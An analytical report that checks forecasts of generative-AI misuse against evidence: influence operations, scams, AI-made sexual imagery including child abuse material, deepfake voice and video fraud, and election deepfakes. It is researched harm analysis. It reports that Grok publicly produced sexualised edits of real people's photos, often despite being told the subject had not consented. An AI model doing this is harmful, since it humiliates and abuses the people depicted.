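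Firms for hire appear in OpenAI's threat reports. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes thousands of comments on Philippine politics, typically praising President Marcos or criticising his vice-president, and connects them to a local marketing company. But such firms existed before text generators, and the reports contain little on what campaigns cost. Labour also still matters. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

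The forecast about scale was right if scale means the amount of text. The Philippine comments were usually ten words or fewer, far too short for the 2019 detector to classify reliably. OpenAI found that another operation, apparently from China, had generated 220 comments about a video attacking a Pakistani activist. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of them were probably fake.

The operators' language also improved, but they remained careless. Chinese-language hackers used ChatGPT to write fluent phishing emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures, according to the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. A Russian operation posted a French video whose caption contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, presumably because no French speaker had checked the caption.

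The prediction about detection looks wrong for hosted models. Each request leaves a record with the provider, and OpenAI said that one group using AI to apply for jobs under false identities had increased its exposure by building AI into its work. Propagandists who run a model on their own computers leave no such record with a provider, so the prediction may still prove right for them.

### How many people the propaganda reached

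OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means the material stayed on one platform or in one community, 2 means it spread over several platforms but few real people picked it up, and 3 means it drew engagement on several platforms. A rating of 6 means it provoked a policy response or another concrete action, such as violence. The ratings below come from OpenAI's June 2025 report and from accounts of its other reports in Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), CyberScoop, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

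| Reported | Operation | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | 2 or lower | Dark Reading |
| June 2025 | "High Five", the Philippine comments | 2 | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | "Sneer Review", the Chinese comments | Low 3 at most | OpenAI |
| June 2026 | China-linked campaigns, including one on US data centres | 1 and 2 | CyberScoop |
| August 2026 | A Russia-linked body with a "sovereignty index" | Low 3 | Council on Foreign Relations |
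| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian comments | 2 | Bot Mutiny |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines", Iranian articles | 4 | Bot Mutiny |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark", a Russian front in Latin America | 5 | Bot Mutiny |

The Iranian case is the most informative because the same operators tried both long and short text. They used ChatGPT to polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published nearly 100 of these articles. The operators' batches of short comments drew few likes or replies. This is the opposite of what OpenAI came to suspect in 2022, although one case can't settle the question. The articles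 presumably did better because editors published them, not because they were long.

"Dark Clark" has the highest rating of any operation OpenAI has disrupted, but it is poor evidence for the power of generated text. Its Russian operators ran a sham research centre. The centre's local employees apparently didn't know who they worked for, and they wrote much of its published material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior, and occasionally to produce fake leaked documents and audio scripts. In the reports, they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

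In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that AI-generated content was not the decisive factor in an operation's success. Some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and the account's popularity seemed to matter much more. Cheap text might achieve so little because it reduces only one of a campaign's costs. If writing takes up a fifth of the budget, with accounts, advertising and staff making up the rest, free writing saves at most a fifth.

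Propaganda can still reach a large audience. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who tracked 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's President Zelenskyy. A Russian campaign planted the stories and used influencers to spread them. Many contained a word that people had almost never used alongside Zelenskyy's name, such as "Cartier", so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both. On average, a story accounted for about 8 per cent of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after its launch.

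This measures attention rather than belief, and Warren and Linvill credit the influencers, not text generators, with spreading the stories. DiResta (2026), who co-wrote the 2023 forecast, says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that the campaigns' influence on public opinion remains in question.

### Fraud and hacking

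Fraudsters need far fewer readers than propagandists do. In February 2026, OpenAI described a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Social media advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, and human workers using ChatGPT later pressed them for payments. The 2023 forecasters had expected real-time chatbots in propaganda, but this one was used for fraud. OpenAI relied mainly on the scammers' messages and could not verify the number of victims or the amount stolen. Another network used ChatGPT to pose as lawyers and US law enforcement, a version of the impersonation that OpenAI had feared in 2019.

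People also use these models to protect themselves. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers used it for scams. The estimate compares how often people use ChatGPT for each purpose, not how much money is lost or saved, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT reduces fraud overall.

In the same report, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models gave attackers novel offensive capabilities. Russian-speaking criminals, for example, had requested innocuous-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them into password-stealing software elsewhere. The Chinese-language phishing group mainly wanted fewer language errors and faster debugging. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests.

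The October finding still holds for what particular criminals got from ChatGPT, but it is no longer a safe guide to what newer models can do. *OpenAI Gone Awry* (Curl, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in July 2026 that advanced models "can discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems" without access to the source code. Anyone who had treated the October finding as a forecast would have been badly misled within nine months.

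### What providers cannot see

A provider sees only misuse on its own systems. OpenAI had exposed more than 40 networks by October 2025, but this number depends on how hard its investigators looked and on how many offenders chose ChatGPT. OpenAI also stops seeing what people generate once it bans them or they switch to another model. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later submitted reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without it. According to the user, the wider effort ran AI models, especially Chinese ones, on its own equipment.

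Open-weight models widen this gap. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (September 2026) described a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that had used downloadable Chinese models to run thousands of fake accounts. Social networks could find the accounts, but no company hosting a model would have had the prompts. Provider reports therefore give a minimum for the amount of misuse. They may also make misusers look less competent than they are, if the more careful ones avoid hosted services.

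### Scoring the text forecasts

The table uses the 2019 forecasts by OpenAI and the 2023 forecasts by the three institutions.

| Part | Forecast | Observed | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Fake news, impersonation and spam (2019) | All three, but OpenAI underestimated medical spam and racist role-play | Right kinds, wrong emphasis |
| Offender | State-backed groups (2019); firms for hire (2023) | Both, plus organised scam centres | Mostly right |
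| Timing | Unskilled misuse once an easy interface exists, with no date (2019) | Hundreds of actors stopped by March 2022 | Right order, no date to mark |
| Size | Cheaper, larger and more persuasive campaigns (2023) | More text, usually small audiences, little data on cost | Right on output, unproven on effect |

Correctly predicting the type of misuse and the offenders deserves little credit, since spammers and governments were obvious suspects. Two of OpenAI's inferences were more specific. OpenAI correctly inferred from the deepfake app that an easy interface would attract unskilled misusers. It also limited the length of GPT-3's output based on a comparison with handwritten propaganda, but the limit made little difference.

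## Sexual imagery: from face-swaps and still images to generated video

Since 2017, people have used successive image and video generators to make sexual imagery of real people without their consent. The abuse began with face-swap video, spread to still photographs in 2019, and has since moved into fully generated video. Each time, most of the known victims have been women and girls. No other misuse of generative AI has transferred so consistently, so precedent is more likely to be a good guide to this misuse than to any other.

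### From celebrities to classmates

The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name put the faces of famous actresses on performers in pornographic films. In 2019, Deeptrace, a company that tracked such clips, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as pornography. On the pornographic sites it studied, every victim was a woman and nearly all were entertainers. The 96 per cent figure may be somewhat too high, because part of the sample came from deepfake pornography sites, but sexual imagery was clearly the main use. Yet researchers who build deepfake detectors have given sexual deepfakes little attention.

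DeepNude brought the harm to still photographs in June 2019. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies survived and similar "undressing" tools soon appeared, including one on Telegram. Deeptrace, by then called Sensity, reported in 2020 that users of the Telegram tool had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. Most users who answered a poll said they were mainly interested in women they knew. Face-swapping had required some skill and plenty of footage of the victim, which made celebrities easier targets. Undressing apps required neither, so ordinary women became targets too.

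The abuse reached schools on a large scale in South Korea. In August 2024, journalists there exposed Telegram chat rooms, many of them organised by school or university, where users exchanged faked sexual images of pupils, students and teachers. The National Police Agency recorded 1,202 deepfake sex crimes in 2024, up from 180 in 2023. Police identified 682 suspects, including 548 teenagers, 104 of whom were under 14. Some of the increase must reflect publicity, since victims came forward after the news coverage and police began a crackdown. Teenagers may also be overrepresented among the suspects, because a classmate is easier to trace than a stranger. But even if police had missed another 682 offenders, all of them adults, teenagers would still make up 40 per cent of the total.

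A forecaster working from the 2017 face-swaps would have been right about the type of harm and the sex of the victims, but would probably have expected adult hobbyists to target film stars, and so would have missed the 13-year-old who targets a classmate. That mistake matters for safeguards, because blocking celebrities' names and faces would not protect a schoolgirl, and a warning about prison may not deter a child too young to be prosecuted. South Korea had a closer precedent for the use of Telegram. In the "Nth Room" case of 2019 and 2020, men had used Telegram rooms to sell sexual videos that they had blackmailed women and girls into making.

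British children report similar abuse. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get intimate images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images the child believed were fake, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. It received 397 such reports in all of 2025. The figures include ordinary photo editing, so some of the fakes may not have been made with AI. The figures also do not show how many of the fakes came from classmates rather than blackmailers.

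### Images on one forum

The most detailed counts are of child sexual abuse imagery and come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed. IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reports that users posted 20,254 AI-generated images to one dark web forum in September 2023. IWF analysts assessed the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them unlawful. Of these, 2,562 looked like photographs, and the other 416 were less realistic images, such as cartoons, that UK law also prohibits.

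Nearly everyone on the forum who discussed their methods used open-weight image models on their own computers. Hosted services blocked many of their requests, and offenders also considered the services too risky. The IWF thought that offenders frustrated by the filters would quickly move to other tools. This is displacement, although nobody measured how many switched and how many gave up. The filters presumably did some good if they stopped people who lacked the skill or patience to run a model themselves.

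IWF's *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024) reports that analysts returned to the forum in the spring of 2024 and counted 3,512 unlawful images in a month, up 18 per cent from the first study. ("CSAM" stands for child sexual abuse material.) The rise is weak evidence of a trend, because a few regular contributors had posted large batches of images in the first study, and one such contributor joining or leaving could have changed the total by that much.

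The more important change was in video. The analysts had found no deepfake videos on the forum in October 2023, but found nine in March and April 2024. These were face-swaps, made by methods similar to those used for adult pornography, and the analysts found them more than six years after the first popular face-swaps. Some of the delay may be late discovery, but it shows how hard it is to predict the timing of a harm from the date a tool appears.

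### The forecast that video would follow

The same analysts found a fully AI-generated 18-second video on the open web. It flickered and would not have passed for real footage. IWF's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (July 2024) predicted that AI would soon make such videos more lifelike "in the same way that still images have become photo-realistic."

This is an explicit forecast from one modality to another, and it came true. By July 2025, the IWF reported that AI videos could be "indistinguishable" from genuine footage. In its *Full feature-length AI films of child sexual abuse will be ‘inevitable’* (2025), a senior analyst said that video had followed the same path as still images as demand grew and the tools improved.

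The forecast specified the type of harm, the mechanism and the direction of change, but gave no date beyond "soon" and no estimate of scale. A prediction that analysts would confirm at least 500 realistic AI videos in 2025, for example, would have been much easier to test. The forecast was also unlikely to be wrong. OpenAI had shown the public what Sora could do five months earlier, so someone who knew nothing about the abuse of still images could also have predicted better video. Offenders were already making crude clips and were likely to want better ones.

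The IWF had made a bolder forecast in October 2023, before it found any deepfake videos on the forum. It wrote that realistic video would become "commonplace" at some point, just after inviting readers to imagine the technology in one year or in five. The charity had already seen a few short AI videos elsewhere, so it was not predicting something entirely new. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says that such video "is now commonplace", which would put the outcome well within the five years. The charity was judging its own prediction, and "commonplace" has no fixed threshold, but its video counts support the judgement.

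| Period | AI videos confirmed |
|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 2 |
| July to December 2024 | 11 |
| January to June 2025 | 1,286 |
| July to December 2025 | 2,157 |

The first-half figures come from the IWF's July 2025 announcement. The second-half figures are the annual totals in the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*, 13 and 3,443, minus the first-half figures. The table shows only two videos for the first half of 2024 because the nine from the forum study were counted separately.

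The count rose 117-fold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, then by about two-thirds over the next six months. Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, they were immediately popular with offenders. Undressing apps also began to offer video.

Nobody could have used the record of still images to predict the size of the jump. In July 2024, the IWF described the previous year's growth in AI-generated content as "gradual and not exponential", and the number of unlawful images on the forum had risen 18 per cent in six months. Applying that growth rate to the 13 videos of 2024 would have given a forecast of about 18 for 2025.

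Still images were also a poor guide to how severe the videos would be. In 2025, 65 per cent of the AI videos fell into the most serious category in UK law, compared with 23 per cent of AI stills, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Abuse videos made without AI would have been a better guide, since 43 per cent of them were in that category.

### More abuse or a change of format

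The number of AI videos rose from 13 to 3,443 in a year, but the total number of AI images and videos grew by only 14 per cent, so the number of stills must have fallen. The table counts only realistic material and takes its 2024 figures from IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 7,050 | 4,586 | −2,464 (−35%) |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | +3,430 |
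| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | +966 (+14%) |
| Reports containing them | 193 | 491 | +298 (+154%) |

The 2024 figure for stills is the total minus the 13 videos, assuming that all 13 were realistic. For 2025, the same subtraction gives 4,586, which matches the IWF's count of stills. The IWF also gives a two-year total of 15,036, which implies 7,007 items in 2024 instead of 7,063. With the lower number, stills fell by 34 per cent instead of 35.

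One explanation is that offenders switched from stills to video. Analysts told the IWF they had seen this happen, but the charity doesn't record it. If each missing still had become one video, the switch would account for 2,464 of the 3,430 extra videos, or 72 per cent. There is no reason to expect a one-for-one exchange, though, and if offenders now make one video in place of every 50 stills, the switch would account for only about 49.

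The 2026 figures are evidence against a lasting switch from stills to video. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the charity assessed 6,310 AI stills in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The annual data put the 2025 figure 74 higher, which does not affect the comparison.) Stills were appearing at about 1.8 times their 2024 rate. If offenders had abandoned stills, the number should have stayed low. It seems more likely that video was added to the existing abuse and that the fall in 2025 was temporary, although the new figures do not cover video.

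How hard the charity searches complicates all of these comparisons. It learns of material from the public and from its own searches, and it acknowledged in 2023 that it could raise its AI figures by searching harder for such content. Of the 74 reports of criminal AI material it confirmed between April and September 2024, 16 came from its own searches, according to IWF's *Public exposure to ‘chilling’ AI child sexual abuse images and videos increases* (2024). That release reported a 6 per cent increase, but it compared those six months with the preceding twelve. The monthly rate had more than doubled, from 5.8 reports to 12.3.

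The number of files can also change very differently from the number of reports, because one report may contain hundreds of files. The average report of realistic AI material contained about 37 images and videos in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Finding or missing a few large collections could therefore change the annual file count considerably. The growth in reports is better evidence that the material had spread to more places, although it also depends on where analysts look.

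More searching is still unlikely to explain the rise in video. The charity's confirmed reports of child sexual abuse material of all kinds grew by only 7 per cent in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), so its analysts did not find much more material overall. They may have searched specifically for AI video, but even if this made them ten times as likely to find it, a 26-fold rise would remain. There is also a bias in the other direction, because in 2024 analysts labelled an image or video as AI-generated only if its source or metadata suggested it, and so may have recorded the most convincing fakes as real.

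Stop It Now, a British helpline for people worried about their sexual behaviour towards children, provides a rough independent check. In July 2025, the charity that runs it said that twice as many people had contacted the helpline about their own use of AI images as in the previous year. This figure doesn't depend on where the IWF's analysts search, although publicity may have encouraged people to call. The number of callers could double while the number of videos rose 260-fold, because a few people can make thousands of files.

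Of the callers who said they had viewed AI images, 91 per cent had also viewed abuse images made without AI. People who seek help may not be typical, but the figure suggests many users of the new tools were already viewing abuse material. Their existing interests would explain why the harm transferred so reliably. The number of videos is therefore a poor measure of how many new offenders AI has created.

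### Grok and the limits of foresight

By late 2025, anyone releasing an image generator had eight years of precedent for sexual misuse. In late December, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made it easy to edit photographs on the social network X with its chatbot, Grok. Users began replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Reuters counted 102 requests for bikini pictures in ten minutes on 2 January 2026, and Grok fully complied with at least 21.

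The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It based the estimate on a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had produced. The Center did not examine users' requests, so the 3 million may include pictures of invented people and of people who had consented. The figure for children also cannot be compared with the 4,586 AI stills that the IWF confirmed in 2025, because the Center used a broad definition of "sexualised" and the IWF counts only images that break UK law.

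Even if the true number of victims was a tenth of the estimate, the abuse was enormous. xAI did not need a sophisticated forecast to expect it, because its own Grok video generator had caused the same harm less than five months earlier. The Verge reported in August 2025 that the generator's "spicy" setting made topless clips of Taylor Swift when the user had not asked for nudity.

On 9 January, X responded by restricting image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but people could still use Grok's separate app. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and the British government brought forward a ban on creating such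 images.

These changes only partly solved the problem. Reuters journalists then asked Grok to make sexualised versions of photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. These samples are too small to show whether the safeguards were improving, but they do show that Grok often complied despite a clear warning. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests, so better safeguards were already possible.

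Undressing apps had existed for years before Grok produced such images, but users had to find an app, often pay for it, and then circulate the picture themselves. Grok was available on a social network with hundreds of millions of users, and it published the image underneath the victim's own post. That probably attracted people who would never have looked for an undressing app, and it made the humiliation public at once. These differences weaken a possible defense of xAI, that its marginal risk was low because undressing apps already existed.

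The case also shows how much harm can occur when developers wait for evidence of misuse before acting, even with a hosted system. X could change Grok within weeks, but Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or about three a second, and correcting the system did not recall the copies people had saved.

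## Impersonation by voice and video: fraud and elections

A fake nude can humiliate its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake, but fraud and election interference usually depend on deception. An employee must believe that the boss is on the phone, or a voter must believe that a candidate made the recorded remarks. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) warned of both dangers early on. *Deep Fakes* predicted that machine learning would make fake audio and video of real people ever more realistic and harder to detect, and listed harms ranging from the exploitation of people's identities and companies' opportunities to the manipulation of elections.

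Criminals have since used cloned voices and faces to steal large sums. Nobody has documented a fake video deciding an election, yet most deepfake detection research has focused on fake videos of public figures. The two forecasts are unusually easy to compare because they concerned the same technology and appeared in the same article.

### From a telephone call to a video call

In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive sent it. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the thieves called twice more, first to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money and then to ask for a second payment. The executive refused because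 the reimbursement had not arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number.

The evidence that the criminals used AI is weaker than several officials implied when they told the newspaper that they had not heard of an earlier cybercrime that clearly involved it. The evidence comes from the company's insurer, whose fraud expert said that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The expert also cloned his own voice with commercial software and thought the result sounded real. Investigators never identified a suspect, so the caller may have been a good human mimic.

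In the same article, Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, predicted that fake video could be even more useful to criminals than fake audio. If a video call had a chief executive's voice and familiar facial expressions, he said, "you wouldn't have any doubts at all."

In a very similar case in January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video call with what appeared to be the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) reports that the employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

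Beridze was right about the type of harm, the channel and the kind of victim, although he gave no date and more than four years passed before his forecast came true. The forecast deserves only moderate credit, because criminals were already sending companies emails that impersonated their executives. Someone who knew only about those emails could have predicted both the telephone call and the video call. The 2019 theft added evidence that a familiar voice could persuade an experienced executive to pay.

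Police said the fraudsters had prepared the video for the Arup call in advance from public recordings of the people they impersonated, and that it involved no dialogue with the victim, according to the news site HKFP (2024). The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, adds that the fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining instructions by instant message. A restriction on generating video in real time would therefore not have stopped the theft, but asking the supposed finance chief a question might have exposed it.

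The Arup case was also exceptional. Hong Kong's police began keeping separate figures for deepfake fraud in 2023, and by the end of May 2024 they had recorded only three cases. In one, a gang used a face-swapping program to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. In another, a fake finance chief on a video call obtained nearly HK$4 million from a trading company. In the third, Arup lost about HK$200 million, or 98 per cent of the combined total, so the accuracy of any forecast of the city's losses would have depended almost entirely on whether it included that theft.

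Some of the fraud deceived automated checks instead of people. The Hong Kong Government later described a gang that used deepfake technology to replace the portraits on lost identity cards and then passed the facial recognition checks of online banks. Beridze's forecast concerned a person's doubts and did not cover this kind of fraud.

### The first week of ElevenLabs

After ElevenLabs released its voice-cloning tool in January 2023, the first misuse that journalists found was the hate speech on 4chan, not the fraud that the 2019 theft, taken as a precedent, would have led people to expect. Vice reported that in one clip a voice like the actor Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*, and in another a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's made racist remarks about a congresswoman. Users could sign up quickly and clone a voice from a clean recording of just over a minute.

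The theft was thus a poor guide to who would misuse the tool first and why. But journalists may not discover misuse in the order it happens. Trolls post clips in public because they want an audience, whereas thieves keep quiet and their victims may take weeks to realise they have been robbed.

Deepfake video had started with pornography before spreading to other uses, and a Vice reporter predicted that deepfake audio would spread in the same way. The prediction is hard to prove wrong because it did not name those other uses, but within a year deepfake audio had a political use.

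Within nine days of the release, ElevenLabs had announced that it would stop free users from creating custom voices, release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio, and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023). It had also considered asking for payment details or full identification, or checking every cloning request by hand. It could already trace any clip to the user who had generated it. OpenAI later went further by withholding its own voice tool from general release.

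Charging for custom voices probably discouraged pranksters more than fraudsters, because a subscription is a trivial expense to someone who hopes to steal €220,000. The safeguard suited the misuse ElevenLabs had just seen, which was people trying to amuse a web forum. It was weaker against fraud, which the 2019 theft had given reason to expect.

### What the FBI's figures attribute to AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime from the public, mostly in the United States. Its report for 2025 was the first to count complaints related to AI, of which there were 22,364, with losses of about $893 million. The table's figures for AI-related losses come from the trade publication PPC Land, and those for total losses come from PPC Land, SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) and ASIS's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*.

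| Type of crime, 2025 | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical and customer support fraud | $19.5 million | $2.1 billion | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $19.0 million | – | – |
| Employment fraud | Almost $13 million | – | – |
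| Family-emergency calls | More than $5 million | – | – |
| All complaints | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

The Arup theft was an elaborate version of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. In a family-emergency call, the caller imitates a relative who urgently needs money. These calls are perhaps the best-known use of voice cloning, but they account for only about 0.6 per cent of the AI-related losses. The harm to individual victims can still be serious, since a few thousand dollars may be most of a pensioner's savings.

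According to an FBI table for one state, the label "AI Related" describes the medium or tool rather than a type of crime, and it becomes available only after someone has selected another crime type. Analysts applied it only if the person complaining had mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. The label also covers chatbots that write emails or romantic messages. The $893 million is therefore the amount lost in cases where the victim noticed or suspected some kind of AI, and the share that involved fake voices or video is unknown.

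Many victims likely failed to notice the AI, since the FBI warns that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify." SecureWorld therefore calls the $893 million total "a floor, not a ceiling," which is reasonable for the amount of fraud that involved AI, provided that few people blamed AI mistakenly. But the losses AI caused could be far below $893 million, because someone who would have believed an ordinary email would have lost the same amount without a cloned voice.

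The FBI also infers too much from its own data. Victims lost more than $8 billion to investment fraud, and mentioned AI in cases worth $632 million of that. The FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI is involved, but the gap would be the same if the other cases had not involved AI.

People aged 60 and over suffered 39 per cent of the AI-related losses and 37 per cent of losses of all kinds. We would expect such similar shares if fraudsters were using AI to improve existing schemes rather than to reach a new group of people. But PPC Land notes that the FBI did not track AI-related fraud separately in 2024, so these figures cannot show how fast it is growing.

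### What people predicted about elections

The fraud forecast came true on almost any reading, but the election forecast had several versions, and whether it came true depends on the version. Chesney and Citron's phrase "manipulation of elections" is so broad that a single fake call to discourage voters would satisfy it. They also warned of a "liar's dividend", meaning that once people know anyone can fake a recording, a politician can more easily dismiss a genuine one.

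*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) reports that in 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk over the next two years. Such a ranking is almost impossible to score for accuracy, because it compares risks without giving the probability of any particular event, and even the top-ranked risk may be unlikely.

According to Raza, detection researchers prepared for a more specific danger. They expected convincing videos of public figures to circulate widely enough to change an election or destroy trust in video as evidence. Unlike the other two versions, this prediction could clearly be proven wrong.

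### From Slovakia to the American midterms

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election is the one most often cited as an election that a deepfake may have changed, and the deepfake was audio rather than video. A fake recording of Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, circulated that September during the media silence before the vote. The silence made the recording harder to rebut before people voted. His party came second, but nobody has shown that it would have won without the recording. Fact-checkers identified the fake from its context, not with detection software.

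Automated calls in New Hampshire in January 2024 also used audio to imitate President Biden. Fortune (2024) reported that Pindrop Security, a company that detects voice fraud, found that the caller had used ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs then suspended the account responsible, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, later issued a $6 million fine. The safeguards ElevenLabs had announced a year earlier did not prevent the calls, and Pindrop's analysis helped identify the account only after voters had received them.

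Raza found no documented case in which a fake video decided an election in 2024, although the United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union all voted that year. There were prominent fakes, including a video in Indonesia that recreated the former dictator Suharto, but he had been dead for years, so few viewers can have mistaken it for a recent recording.

The absence of a changed result is good evidence that nothing like the predicted disaster occurred, but much weaker evidence that fakes had no effect. Suppose 20 per cent of voters hear a fake recording targeting one of two candidates, and 1 in 50 of those listeners switches from that candidate to the other. This moves 0.4 per cent of the vote and reduces the targeted candidate's lead by 0.8 percentage points, which would decide only a very close contest. To document the effect, an investigator would also have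 to separate it from everything else that influenced voters in the final days.

Nieman Lab reported in November 2026 that campaigns had bought AI-made advertisements for that month's American midterm elections. An advertisement containing an invented speech by an opponent would fit the forecast, since its technique and target match what researchers had feared, but an artificial picture of a factory or a crowd usually would not, because it attributes no words or actions to a real person.

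The buyers were also campaigns paying for advertising in their own country, rather than a hostile government or an anonymous forger. The midterms therefore support the forecast that campaigns would use AI-made material, but not the forecast that fake video would decide elections, because the purchase of an advertisement is not evidence that it deceived anyone or changed a vote.

### What 438 detection papers were about

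*The Deepfakes We Missed* appeared in May 2026, before those elections. In it, Raza, a researcher at the Vector Institute in Toronto, argues that the main obstacle to defending people against deepfakes is now the choice of what to detect, rather than the ability of detectors. Raza compares the distribution of threats that researchers studied with the distribution of harms that people suffered.

For the first, Raza searched a database of scholarly work with 40 sets of keywords and narrowed the results to 438 papers from 2017 to 2025. Most came from major conferences and journals in machine learning, computer vision and signal processing. Forty-nine of the 438 were surveys or other work that addressed no particular threat. The table divides the remaining 389 papers and 13 widely cited benchmarks, which are shared datasets that researchers use to test their detectors.

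| Threat | Papers | Share of 389 | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-swap and talking-head video of public figures | 276 | 71.0% | 10 |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% | 3 |
| Intimate imagery of private individuals | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Fakes passed through messaging services | 1 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Researchers have covered telephone fraud less well than the share for voices suggests. Nearly all of those papers test detectors on finished recordings, which the program can analyse in full before it gives a result. A grandmother who hears what sounds like her grandson pleading for bail needs a warning within seconds, and poor telephone sound removes some of the clues detectors use. Raza found no paper on detecting fake voices under these conditions.

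For the second distribution, Raza combined hotline data, FBI reports, incident databases, surveys of victims and well-known cases. These sources point to voice-clone fraud and to intimate imagery made by victims' peers, which is the harm that spread through South Korean schools. Raza proposes three lines of research: detecting cloned voices during phone calls, helping victims find intimate images without the images leaving their devices, and identifying fakes on users' devices before messaging services encrypt them.

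### Problems with the classification

A program searched each paper's title and abstract for keywords, each worth one to four points, and put the paper in the category with the most points. Raza did not check a sample by hand, so the program's error rate is unknown. To compensate, the program puts tied papers in the less common category, which works against Raza's conclusion, and gives each decision a confidence rating.

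The tie rule helps less than it seems to, because it applies only when categories score equally. Raza acknowledges that the public-figure category has the most keyword rules, so a paper on intimate imagery that also names several face-swap benchmarks could score higher as public-figure research.

The confidence ratings are more reassuring. About 34 papers (7.8 per cent) had low confidence ratings. Even if the program had wrongly assigned all of them to public-figure video, that category would still have 242 papers, or 62 per cent. Raza more cautiously puts the share at roughly half. Errors among the remaining papers could lower it further, but they would have to be very common to change the ranking.

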